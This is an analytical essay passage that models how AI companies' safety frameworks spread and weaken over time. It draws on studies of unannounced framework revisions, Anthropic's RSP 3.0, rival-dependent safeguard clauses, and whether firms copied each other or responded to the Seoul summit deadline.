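The effect is less gradual where there is a tipping point. In the earlier example of outsiders who penalise holdouts, the gap was 4x − 1 and the tipping point was 25%. A loss rate of 0.2 raises the tipping point to 32% and lowers the upper resting point from 100% to 93%. At a loss rate of 0.55, the full practice can still hold at 68% of firms, but at 0.6 it disappears no matter how many firms start with it. A practice that two thirds of firms follow properly could be close to collapse.

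### Credit for the document alone

So far, a firm with a hollow version earns no more than a firm with nothing. But it still has the document, and customers or regulators may give it some of the credit. Suppose the full practice brings a benefit of 0.7 a year and costs 0.2, while the hollow version costs nothing and brings a fraction q of the benefit. If every firm has at least the hollow version, the gap between full and hollow adopters is

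0.7 (1 − q) − 0.2

When q is zero, the gap is 0.5 and the full practice settles at 60%, as before. If outsiders give hollow adopters 30% of the credit, the full practice settles at 31%. It dies out if they give more than 43%, and above 71% it would die out even if m were zero, because firms would gain by copying the hollow version. So whether a demanding practice survives depends heavily on whether outsiders notice when a firm weakens it.

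### How firms revise their frameworks

Zhu measured how much a reader could learn about companies' revisions from the companies' own accounts, such as changelogs and announcements. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive framework versions from seven companies, and counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose or what followed from a test result.

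Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations. The companies also added 173 commitments, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision.

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The accounts of the other eight left 252 of 392 material changes (64%) without a clear announcement. For 134 of those, the company named the commitment or its general type without explaining what had changed, and for the remaining 118 it gave no indication at all.

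Google DeepMind, for example, had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an illustration of dangerously fast AI research. It removed the figure in version 3.0, while announcing that it had sharpened its capability levels. OpenAI made its commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access discretionary, and did not mention this in any of the twelve items in its changelog.

Companies failed to clearly announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. They may have wanted to hide bad news, or the people who write changelogs may be keener to describe what they have built. If vague mentions count as announcements, the difference nearly disappears, with 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings unannounced.

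These counts give a rough upper estimate of m. Anthropic's revision of October 2024 weakened, removed or moved 47 of 73 commitments that were thirteen months old. OpenAI's revision of April 2025 did the same to 30 of 41 that were sixteen months old. If all of these changed commitments had lost all their substance, m would be about 1 a year at both companies, twice the value of D used above. The true rate is surely lower, because many weakenings were partial and, under Zhu's rules, a commitment counted as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another. Meta's revision weakened or removed only 11 of 49.

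Claude models did the first pass of coding and the reliability checks, and Zhu, who wrote the rules, settled the disputes. No other person coded the changes independently, which is a serious limitation that Zhu acknowledges. Two further Claude models largely agreed with the final codes on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction. Agreement on whether the company had announced the change was only about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The 75% figure is therefore more reliable than the 64% figure. The 64% figure also falls to 49% when Zhu counts sections of a framework instead of single commitments.

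All these figures describe texts. A company could test its models more carefully under a vaguer policy, or less carefully under a stricter one.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

The revision that Anthropic published on 24 February 2026 had the most material changes of any in Zhu's sample. It weakened, removed or moved 56 of the previous version's 69 commitments, strengthened four and added 26 new ones.

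*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a London research institute, compares the old and new policies. The old policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
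|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | No such commitment |
| Protecting model weights from state-backed thieves | Required at a higher capability level | Recommended to the whole industry |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
| Plans for future safeguards | Broad standards, largely undefined | A public roadmap of specific but non-binding goals |
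| Reporting on overall risk | No regular report | A risk report every three to six months |
| Better safeguards at a rival | No commitment | A serious effort to match them if the cost is similar |

The risk reports go further than system cards because Anthropic must assess the overall level of risk and explain why it went ahead. They also cover models it uses only internally, if those pose significant extra risks. Outside experts have to review a report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has removed a significant part of the text.

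In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Test results were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. The federal government had done little about AI safety. Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, and Anthropic cited RAND, a research organisation, which judged in a report that nobody could currently achieve the highest level of security. Anthropic could have made compliance easy by defining the later safeguards loosely, but it thought this would betray the policy's purpose.

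Williams and Freund describe two further arguments. Anthropic believes that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have forced the company to stop.

The timing fits the earlier suggestion that payoffs barely select against a promise to halt until a model comes close to triggering it. The promise barely constrained Anthropic in 2023, when the relevant capabilities were far off. By 2026 they were closer, and the company said it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels.

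Critics have made several objections:

- **The promise had some force.** Williams and Freund think that dropping it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have damaged its reputation.
- **Anthropic let people overestimate the promise.** A footnote in the old policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if rivals lacked similar ones, yet many readers thought the promise was binding. Some of them now trust the new commitments less.
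- **Rivals may copy only the retreat.** Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and they could drop their own promises to pause without adopting risk reports.
- **Anthropic still marks its own work.** It sets the goals in the roadmap, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports.
- **Its argument calls for more regulation.** If no company can afford to stop alone, Anthropic should be pressing harder for rules that apply to all of them.

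Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the policy more favourably as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an open admission to a promise it would not keep. This is a good argument for candour, but it does less to address the worry about rivals, who can copy a weaker policy whatever the motives behind it.

The loss-rate model cannot represent a firm that drops one commitment and adds another. An adoption table can record that Anthropic's framework continues, its promise to pause lapses, and its risk reports begin as a new practice that other firms might copy. Whether the change made anyone safer is a separate question that depends on how good the reports are and whether Anthropic would really have paused.

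### Safeguards that depend on rivals

The footnote in Anthropic's old policy was not unusual. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies judged their models' risk partly by what was already available elsewhere. The table describes the frameworks in force in October 2025.

| Company | When weaker safeguards might be enough |
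|---|---|
| Anthropic | A rival has passed a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| OpenAI | A rival has released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | The model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | The catastrophe could happen without this particular model |
| Microsoft | Existing tools, including open-weight models, already give similar help |
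| Amazon | Public research and existing tools already give similar help |

Microsoft's and Amazon's wording is the least explicit, and they may not apply it to rivals' models in this way. OpenAI attached the most conditions. It would first have to rigorously confirm the facts. It would also have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the rival and avoid meaningfully increasing overall risk.

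These clauses may themselves have spread by copying. The first frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such clause. Anthropic broadened its own in October 2024, Google DeepMind added one in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April. OpenAI's change came ten months before Anthropic's version 3.0, so version 3.0 cannot have prompted it.

The companies reason that strict safeguards achieve little if a criminal can simply use a rival's model. Williams and colleagues reply that this holds only if the criminal knows about the laxer model, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using two models together. The argument fails more plainly for accidents such as bad health advice, because harm grows with the number of people who use an unsafe model. Companies also struggle to judge a rival's model when they cannot always judge their own. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger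 safeguards in 2025 without having established whether the model needed them.

To put such clauses into the equation, let the loss rate depend on how many firms lack the full practice, so that m = k(1 − x). The equation then becomes

dx/dt = x (1 − x) (D − k)

The clauses therefore work like a cut in the payoff gap. With D = 0.5 and k = 0.3, the practice can still reach every firm, but more slowly. With k = 0.6, it declines from any share below 100%, so even after full adoption, one firm leaving is enough to start the decline. A clause that a single careless rival can trigger is even more dangerous, because it can apply when nearly all firms are careful.

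Williams and colleagues also warn of a slow decline in which each step looks harmless. If each of twelve firms in turn accepts 5% more risk than it finds, the level of risk rises by about 80%.

Firms could use the same mechanism to raise standards. Anthropic's new commitment to match a rival's better safeguards does this in principle, though its condition about cost leaves the company much discretion.

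### Grades for frameworks and for conduct

The Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators for its Summer 2026 index. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, and the institute urged the company to reverse it.

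| Company | Published framework, June 2026 | Grade for framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | C− | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | D | F |
| Z.ai | No | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F |
| Mistral | No | F | F |

xAI's framework earned it only one step more than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received without one. The reviewers credited those two companies for having safety teams. They criticised xAI for naming no one with authority to act when a model crosses a threshold, which made its thresholds "effectively non-binding". A simple count of frameworks would put xAI level with Anthropic.

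The grades are the opinions of expert reviewers, who could weight the indicators as they liked. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the controls they need. Disclosure also affects the grades. xAI's overall grade fell from D to F in about six months, during which it stopped answering the institute's survey.

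The frameworks look even weaker when judged by the standards of aviation or nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores twelve companies and finds a median of 18%. Anthropic scores highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

Governance has the widest gap between the median score (20%) and the score a company would get by combining every company's best practices (75%). Eight of the twelve companies scored zero for having a senior executive responsible for risk, and seven scored zero for internal audits. Banks and nuclear operators have had both for decades, so AI companies had examples to follow. Stelling and colleagues suggest that firms are failing to adopt known practices in governance, whereas in risk analysis the methods may not exist yet.

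They also found that companies outside the leading group made some of the best individual commitments, scoring highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. G42, for instance, scored 90% for its risk committee. The leaders may be able to learn from smaller developers, or smaller developers may find it easy to make promises that their less capable models will never require them to keep.

Both assessments mostly cover what companies publish about their policies. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that 16 companies had acted on the same eight commitments. The companies had accepted these in 2023 and 2024, and they included outside testing, protection of model weights and public reporting. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's public documents up to the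 end of 2024.

All sixteen companies had signed, but they could show that they met only 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45%.

Some of this shortfall reflects work that firms did but did not publicize. Firms have good reason to keep security measures secret, and most of the commitments did not require them to publish evidence. Other scores are too high because a firm that made no image or audio models automatically passed the indicators on labelling such content. The study also has no scores from before the pledge, so it cannot show that signing changed what any firm did.

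The gap between early and late signatories has more than one possible explanation. The two groups signed only two months apart and both had more than fifteen months to act, so the extra time explains little of it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledge suited the first group's business better. Six of the seven firms in that group belonged to the Frontier Model Forum and averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, much like the later signatories.

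### Hospitals and chemical plants

*Customization Or Conformity?* (Westphal and colleagues, 1997) found a similar difference between early and late adopters among more than 2,700 American hospitals. The hospitals had taken up total quality management, a method of improving an organisation's work by constantly measuring and adjusting it. Early adopters tailored the method to their own needs and became more efficient, while later adopters gained legitimacy by taking up the standard form.

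If AI firms behave like those hospitals, D has two parts, a benefit from the substance and a benefit from looking normal. The second grows as the practice spreads, and a firm can get it without the substance, so late copies should have less substance than early ones. The hospitals also show that a changed copy can be better than the original. Early adopters altered the method because they wanted it to work, so counting every alteration as a loss would have overstated the loss rate. Anthropic defends version 3.0 in much the same way.

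The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a closer parallel to a safety pledge. The industry's American trade association started it in 1989 in response to the industry's poor public image, according to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004). Members promised to improve their environmental and safety performance, but the programme had no penalties for those that fell short and, until 2002, no outside certification.

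King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether industry self-regulation worked. According to Lenox in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), members in a sample of 1,500 companies reduced their pollution significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole, after allowing for plant size and product type. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

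The result does not prove that membership made firms careless, because companies with worse prospects of improvement may have been keener to join, having more need of the programme's reputation. Either way, membership was a poor guide to how fast a firm was cleaning up, so a count of adopters would have been a poor measure of progress. Like Responsible Care, the AI pledges made at Seoul and to the White House have no formal penalties, although an AI company that breaks its published framework can now be fined in California.

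ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, relies more on outside checks. Independent auditors can certify that a company has the required management system, but they don't certify that it pollutes less than its competitors. Such certification should lower the loss rate for whatever the auditors inspect and do little for the rest.

AI audits could have the same weakness. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will check whether large developers follow their own frameworks, which the developers can rewrite. Zhu points out that an auditor who reads only the current text accepts every unannounced weakening as the new baseline. California already requires a company to publish a justification within thirty days of a material change, but the justification need not list what changed. In Zhu's sample, the share of changes without a clear announcement was 60% before the California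 law took effect and 67% afterwards. The sample includes only three revisions from before and five from after, so the difference means little.

Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the old text would meet most of this requirement. The one Anthropic published when it moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 showed all five material changes, two of which were unclear in the company's written summaries.

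## Checking whether copying explains the record

An adoption record can match the replicator equation even if no firm copied another. *Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) cites the sociologist Max Weber's example of people in a street who all open their umbrellas when a shower starts, because they are responding to the rain and not to one another.

### Other reasons for firms to act alike

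In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell distinguished three ways organisations come to resemble each other (summarised in *Technohybridism*, 2026). Organisations may obey the same rules or depend on the same powerful body, imitate others when uncertain, or employ staff who share professional norms. Only imitation fits the replicator equation, and the spread of safety frameworks has at least five other possible explanations.

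| Explanation | Evidence for it | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| A common deadline | Sixteen firms promised a framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 | Three firms published before anyone had made the promise |
| Law | California and the EU now have rules on frameworks | The rules took effect after all twelve firms had published, though some may have anticipated them |
| Shared staff and advisers | METR proposed the idea in 2023 and has worked with at least five of the twelve | Those five published up to seventeen months apart |
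| Joint drafting | At least six of the twelve belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which described the frameworks' common elements in 2024 | The other adopters, such as Naver and G42 |
| The same new capabilities | Leading models became more dangerous at about the same time | Cohere and Naver published, while Alibaba, with stronger models, did not |

These explanations can all be partly true, and some of them can work through copying.

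### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski described this difficulty in 1993 and named it the reflection problem. Someone who sees a person and their mirror image move together, but doesn't know how mirrors work, can't tell which movement causes the other. A firm's conduct and its industry's average conduct also move together, whether firms influence one another or respond to the same events.

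A small model shows why more data of the same kind don't help. Suppose a firm's chance of having a practice is a + bx + cz, where x is the share of all firms that have it, b is the strength of copying, z is outside pressure and c is the direct effect of that pressure. Averaged over all firms, the chance must equal x itself, so

x = (a + cz)/(1 − b)

Suppose that 20% of firms have the practice without pressure (z = 0) and 60% with it (z = 1). Either of two sets of values gives exactly these shares. In the first, a = 0.2, b = 0 and c = 0.4, so there is no copying. In the second, a = 0.1, b = 0.5 and c = 0.2, so copying doubles the effect of the pressure.

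Dates can rule out some copying, because a firm can't copy a document that doesn't exist yet. But if outside pressure grows over time, it raises both the number of earlier adopters and the chance that the next firm adopts. Later adopters can then appear to have copied earlier ones even if they didn't.

### The doctors and the antibiotic

One of the best-known studies of how innovations spread dates from the 1950s. The sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel traced when 125 doctors in four Illinois cities first prescribed tetracycline, a new antibiotic. They also asked the doctors whom they turned to for advice and discussion. For decades, researchers treated the results as evidence that doctors adopted the drug because their colleagues had.

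Van den Bulte and Lilien accounted for marketing, which the earlier analyses had left out. Lederle, the first company to sell tetracycline, had planned 105 mailings to every doctor in the country in the first year, and its sales representatives also called on doctors. To measure marketing, Van den Bulte and Lilien counted advertising pages in three medical journals each month, letting the effect of old advertisements fade by 25% a month.

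They then analysed 121 of the doctors over 17 months, using four measures of each doctor's exposure to colleagues who already prescribed the drug. When the model left out advertising, all four measures had a significant effect, and the odds of adopting were two to three times as high for the most exposed doctors as for those with no exposure. None of the measures was significant once the model included advertising. A model with advertising but no influence from colleagues fitted the data about as well as one with both.

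This doesn't prove that colleagues had no influence. Exposure to colleagues and Lederle's advertising rose together, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.80, so their effects are hard to separate in the data. The advertising figure was also the same for every doctor in a given month, so its apparent effect may have come from something else that grew over the period. When doctors were asked what had first influenced them, 57% credited sales representatives and 7% credited colleagues, but colleagues were the most common final source of information, at 28%.

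Burt (1987), in *Social Contagion and Innovation*, had already concluded from the same data that contagion was not the main factor. A later reanalysis disputes the finding about marketing and again finds that colleagues had an effect. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, a separate study of doctors in Manhattan, found that marketing and contagion both mattered, with contagion adding about 11% to the effect of marketing. The case is a reason not to infer copying from a curve, but it doesn't show that copying is rare.

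### What the shape of a curve can show

Even without data on who influenced whom, the shape of the adoption curve may rule out some explanations. *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (Young, 2009) derives the shapes that various processes produce when adopters differ from one another. In the table, x is again the adoption share.

| Why firms adopt | Growth of x | Shape |
|---|---|---|
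| Each acts separately, after a delay | λ(1 − x) | Fastest at the start, then slows |
| Contagion: contact with an adopter or an outside source | (λx + γ)(1 − x) | Cannot speed up after 50% |
| Conformity: enough others have adopted | λ(F(x) − x) | Slows from the start or takes off very fast; can stall |
| Learning: adopters' results look good enough | λ(F(r) − x) | Slows at first, may speed up later, even past 50% |

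λ is the speed at which firms respond, and γ is the strength of outside sources, such as advertisements. F is the fraction of firms whose threshold for adopting has been reached. In the conformity model, the threshold is a share of adopters, while in the learning model it is an amount of experience, r, which builds up as long as anyone uses the practice. The contagion model is the two-option replicator equation when γ is zero and λ equals the payoff gap.

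Young proves that under contagion, the growth rate of x divided by x(1 − x) must fall over time, however much the adopters differ. This quantity is the rate of change of the log odds, used earlier to estimate the payoff gap. For safety frameworks, it was about 5 a year between mid-May and early July 2024, zero for the next seven months, about 37 a year during fifteen days in February 2025, and zero since then. The rise from zero to about 37 doesn't fit contagion.

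Conformity could explain why adoption stopped. In one of Young's examples, thresholds follow a bell curve around 50%, and adoption stalls at 50% because too few people are willing to adopt next. Adoption of frameworks would stall at 60% if each of the remaining eight firms were waiting for a larger majority. But conformity can't easily explain why adoption stayed at 25% for seven months and then took off, since the number of adopters didn't change during those months.

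Learning explains the long pause since February 2025 less well. Firms have kept gaining experience with frameworks, so if that experience were favourable, some of the eight should have joined by now. They may have judged that the benefits other firms get would not cover their own costs.

Young warns that this kind of analysis is "not an identification strategy" and can't replace good data on individual adopters. The analysis also assumes a large population whose members meet at random. With twenty firms, chance alone can produce pauses and bursts, though probably not ones this extreme.

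### Testing the curve on safety frameworks

The simplest test is to fit the replicator equation to adoption at two dates and check its forecast for a third. Three of the twenty Seoul signatories had a framework in May 2024, and twelve had one in March 2025.

The first figure depends on hindsight, because NVIDIA, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined only on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025). Some of the intermediate dates are also uncertain. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four frameworks in September 2024 but left out the one Naver had published in June. METR's link to xAI's draft opens a file dated 20 February, ten days after the date in Zhu's list. Neither discrepancy affects the counts for May 2024 and the end of March 2025.

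Between those dates, the odds of adoption rose from 3/17 to 12/8, a factor of 8.5 in ten months. At the same pace, they would have risen by a further factor of 6.9 by the end of December 2025, to about ten adopters for each non-adopter, or eighteen firms. METR still counted twelve that month. By September 2026, nearly all twenty firms would have adopted at that pace, but the count had still not changed. The original sixteen firms followed the same pattern. Their adopters rose from three to ten and would have reached fourteen or fifteen by the end of December 2025, but the count was still ten.

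The forecast probably didn't fail by chance. If firms had adopted one at a time, at random, at the rate the curve implies, the chance of no adoptions in those nine months would have been about one in 10,000. So the test rejects copying with a payoff gap that is constant over time and the same for every firm. Copying could still have occurred if the gap shrank as frameworks became common, or if the remaining firms have different customers and regulators.

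Two points could never have shown that the curve was the right one, because other curves pass through them just as well.

| Assumption | Forecast for December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Firms copy one another at a constant payoff gap | 18 |
| Each remaining firm adopts separately at a constant rate | 16 |
| The same number of firms adopt each month | 20 |
| Nobody adopts after the deadline | 12 |
| Actual count | 12 |

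The deadline explains the timing much better. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the sixteen organisations that promised to publish a framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. After Naver published in June 2024, twelve of the sixteen still had not. Six of them published between 3 and 11 February. NVIDIA followed on 17 February, ten days after signing. Even at its steepest, the fitted curve would produce only about half an adoption every fifteen days.

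The deadline also explains why publication stopped, because no later date had been set. It is worse at explaining how many firms published, since six of the original sixteen issued nothing that METR counts as a framework. Firms faced no penalty for breaking the promise, so something else must have determined which ones kept it.

Concern for reputation is one possible reason firms published safety frameworks. In May 2024, a commentator complained in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* that people hardly read the existing frameworks and mainly noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had safety plans while other companies did not. If that was right, firms without a framework had a reason to publish even a weak one. They may have published because they wanted to match their rivals, with the deadline affecting only the timing.

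### Did rivals copy Anthropic?

When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it listed the policy's effect on rivals among its successes. It had hoped to start a "race to the top", and wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own.

The timing fits copying better for OpenAI than for Google DeepMind. Anthropic published its framework on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI followed after three months and Google DeepMind after eight. Google DeepMind's framework also appeared four days before the Seoul summit opened, so the company may have timed it for the summit.

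The three documents all tie stronger safeguards to specified levels of dangerous capability, but they use different terms. Anthropic defined "AI Safety Levels", each with its own set of safeguards. OpenAI graded every model from low to critical in several categories of risk, and allowed release only if the grade after safeguards was medium or below. Google DeepMind set "Critical Capability Levels" for each type of danger. One would expect this pattern whether the later firms had borrowed Anthropic's idea and written their own text or all three had started from the same outside proposal.

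METR had made such a proposal in 2023, and its staff had tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it that March, so OpenAI was working with them six months before Anthropic's policy appeared. On 26 October 2023, five weeks after Anthropic published, OpenAI announced that a new team would write what it then called a risk-informed development policy. OpenAI may have been responding to Anthropic, or it may already have had the project under way. The announcement also came shortly before governments and companies met at a summit at Bletchley Park at the start of November. Researchers had reviewed companies' statements on safety frameworks before the summit, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*.

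Anthropic also suggests that some rivals followed it in using classifiers to block dangerous biological requests. The evidence for a common cause is stronger here. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that new models would help someone make a biological weapon. Firms that get the same test result may choose the same remedy without copying one another.

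Anthropic's claim is therefore plausible for OpenAI and weaker for Google DeepMind. In both cases, METR's influence is hard to separate from Anthropic's. Anthropic also had a reason to claim credit, because it withdrew its promise to pause in the same announcement.

There is better evidence that the first three frameworks together influenced later ones. In March 2025, METR checked the other nine frameworks for nine elements that the first three shared. G42 and Microsoft had all nine elements, Meta and Amazon had eight, Magic had seven, Naver and xAI had five, and Cohere and NVIDIA had three. Much of this similarity probably came through governments. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) describes the Seoul commitments as drawing on the three existing frameworks. The commitments asked signatories to set risk thresholds and to promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not contain.

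Two governments picked up an idea from three firms and asked thirteen others to adopt it by the same date. In that sense the deadline was a means of copying. But unlike copying in the replicator equation, this copying didn't depend on payoffs.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Dated drafts would be the most direct evidence about the early frameworks. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind had a draft with capability thresholds before 19 September 2023, Anthropic's published policy can't have been the source of that draft. Later drafts could show when the firms added particular ideas and where those ideas came from.

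Shared wording is also better evidence of copying than shared headings. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a set of AI safety commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found close similarities to the Seoul text, including some identical language, and thought Seoul had directly inspired the commitments. The companies probably did copy from Seoul, but they left out its central demand, that companies set red lines and decide what to do when a model crosses them.

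To test whether payoffs drive the copying, researchers need to know what firms do after a rival visibly gains or loses from a practice. Suppose a large bank publicly dropped a supplier for having no safety framework. If firms copy success, those competing for the bank's business should adopt frameworks soon afterwards, and firms that sell to consumers should respond less. A common deadline or a new law would not produce that difference. Van den Bulte and Lilien note that information, social pressure and fear of losing ground to rivals often produce the same patterns in adoption data, so even good evidence of copying would not show why firms copy.

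Firms that did not sign the Seoul pledge had no deadline to publish a framework, and none of them appeared on METR's list until DeepSeek published its policy in December 2026. This suggests that the pledge mattered, but firms that already intended to publish may have been readier to sign. Magic, for example, published its framework seven months before it signed. None of the three Chinese signatories has published one, so the pledge alone achieved little in China. If Alibaba or Moonshot now follows DeepSeek without a government order, that will be better evidence of copying than anything that happened in February 2025.

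There may be too few whole frameworks to show whether firms copy successful rivals. Suppose a rival's success raised each remaining signatory's chance of adopting within six months from 10% to 20%. The chance that none of the eight adopted would fall only from 43% to 17%, so even a strong effect could easily go unnoticed.

Counting each part of a framework separately provides many more cases. Stelling and colleagues graded 780 combinations of firm and criterion. If researchers dated when each commitment first appeared, they could check whether firms revising their frameworks tend to add commitments that close rivals recently added more often than equally useful ones that only distant firms have made. They would still have to record which advisers each firm used and what the law required at the time.
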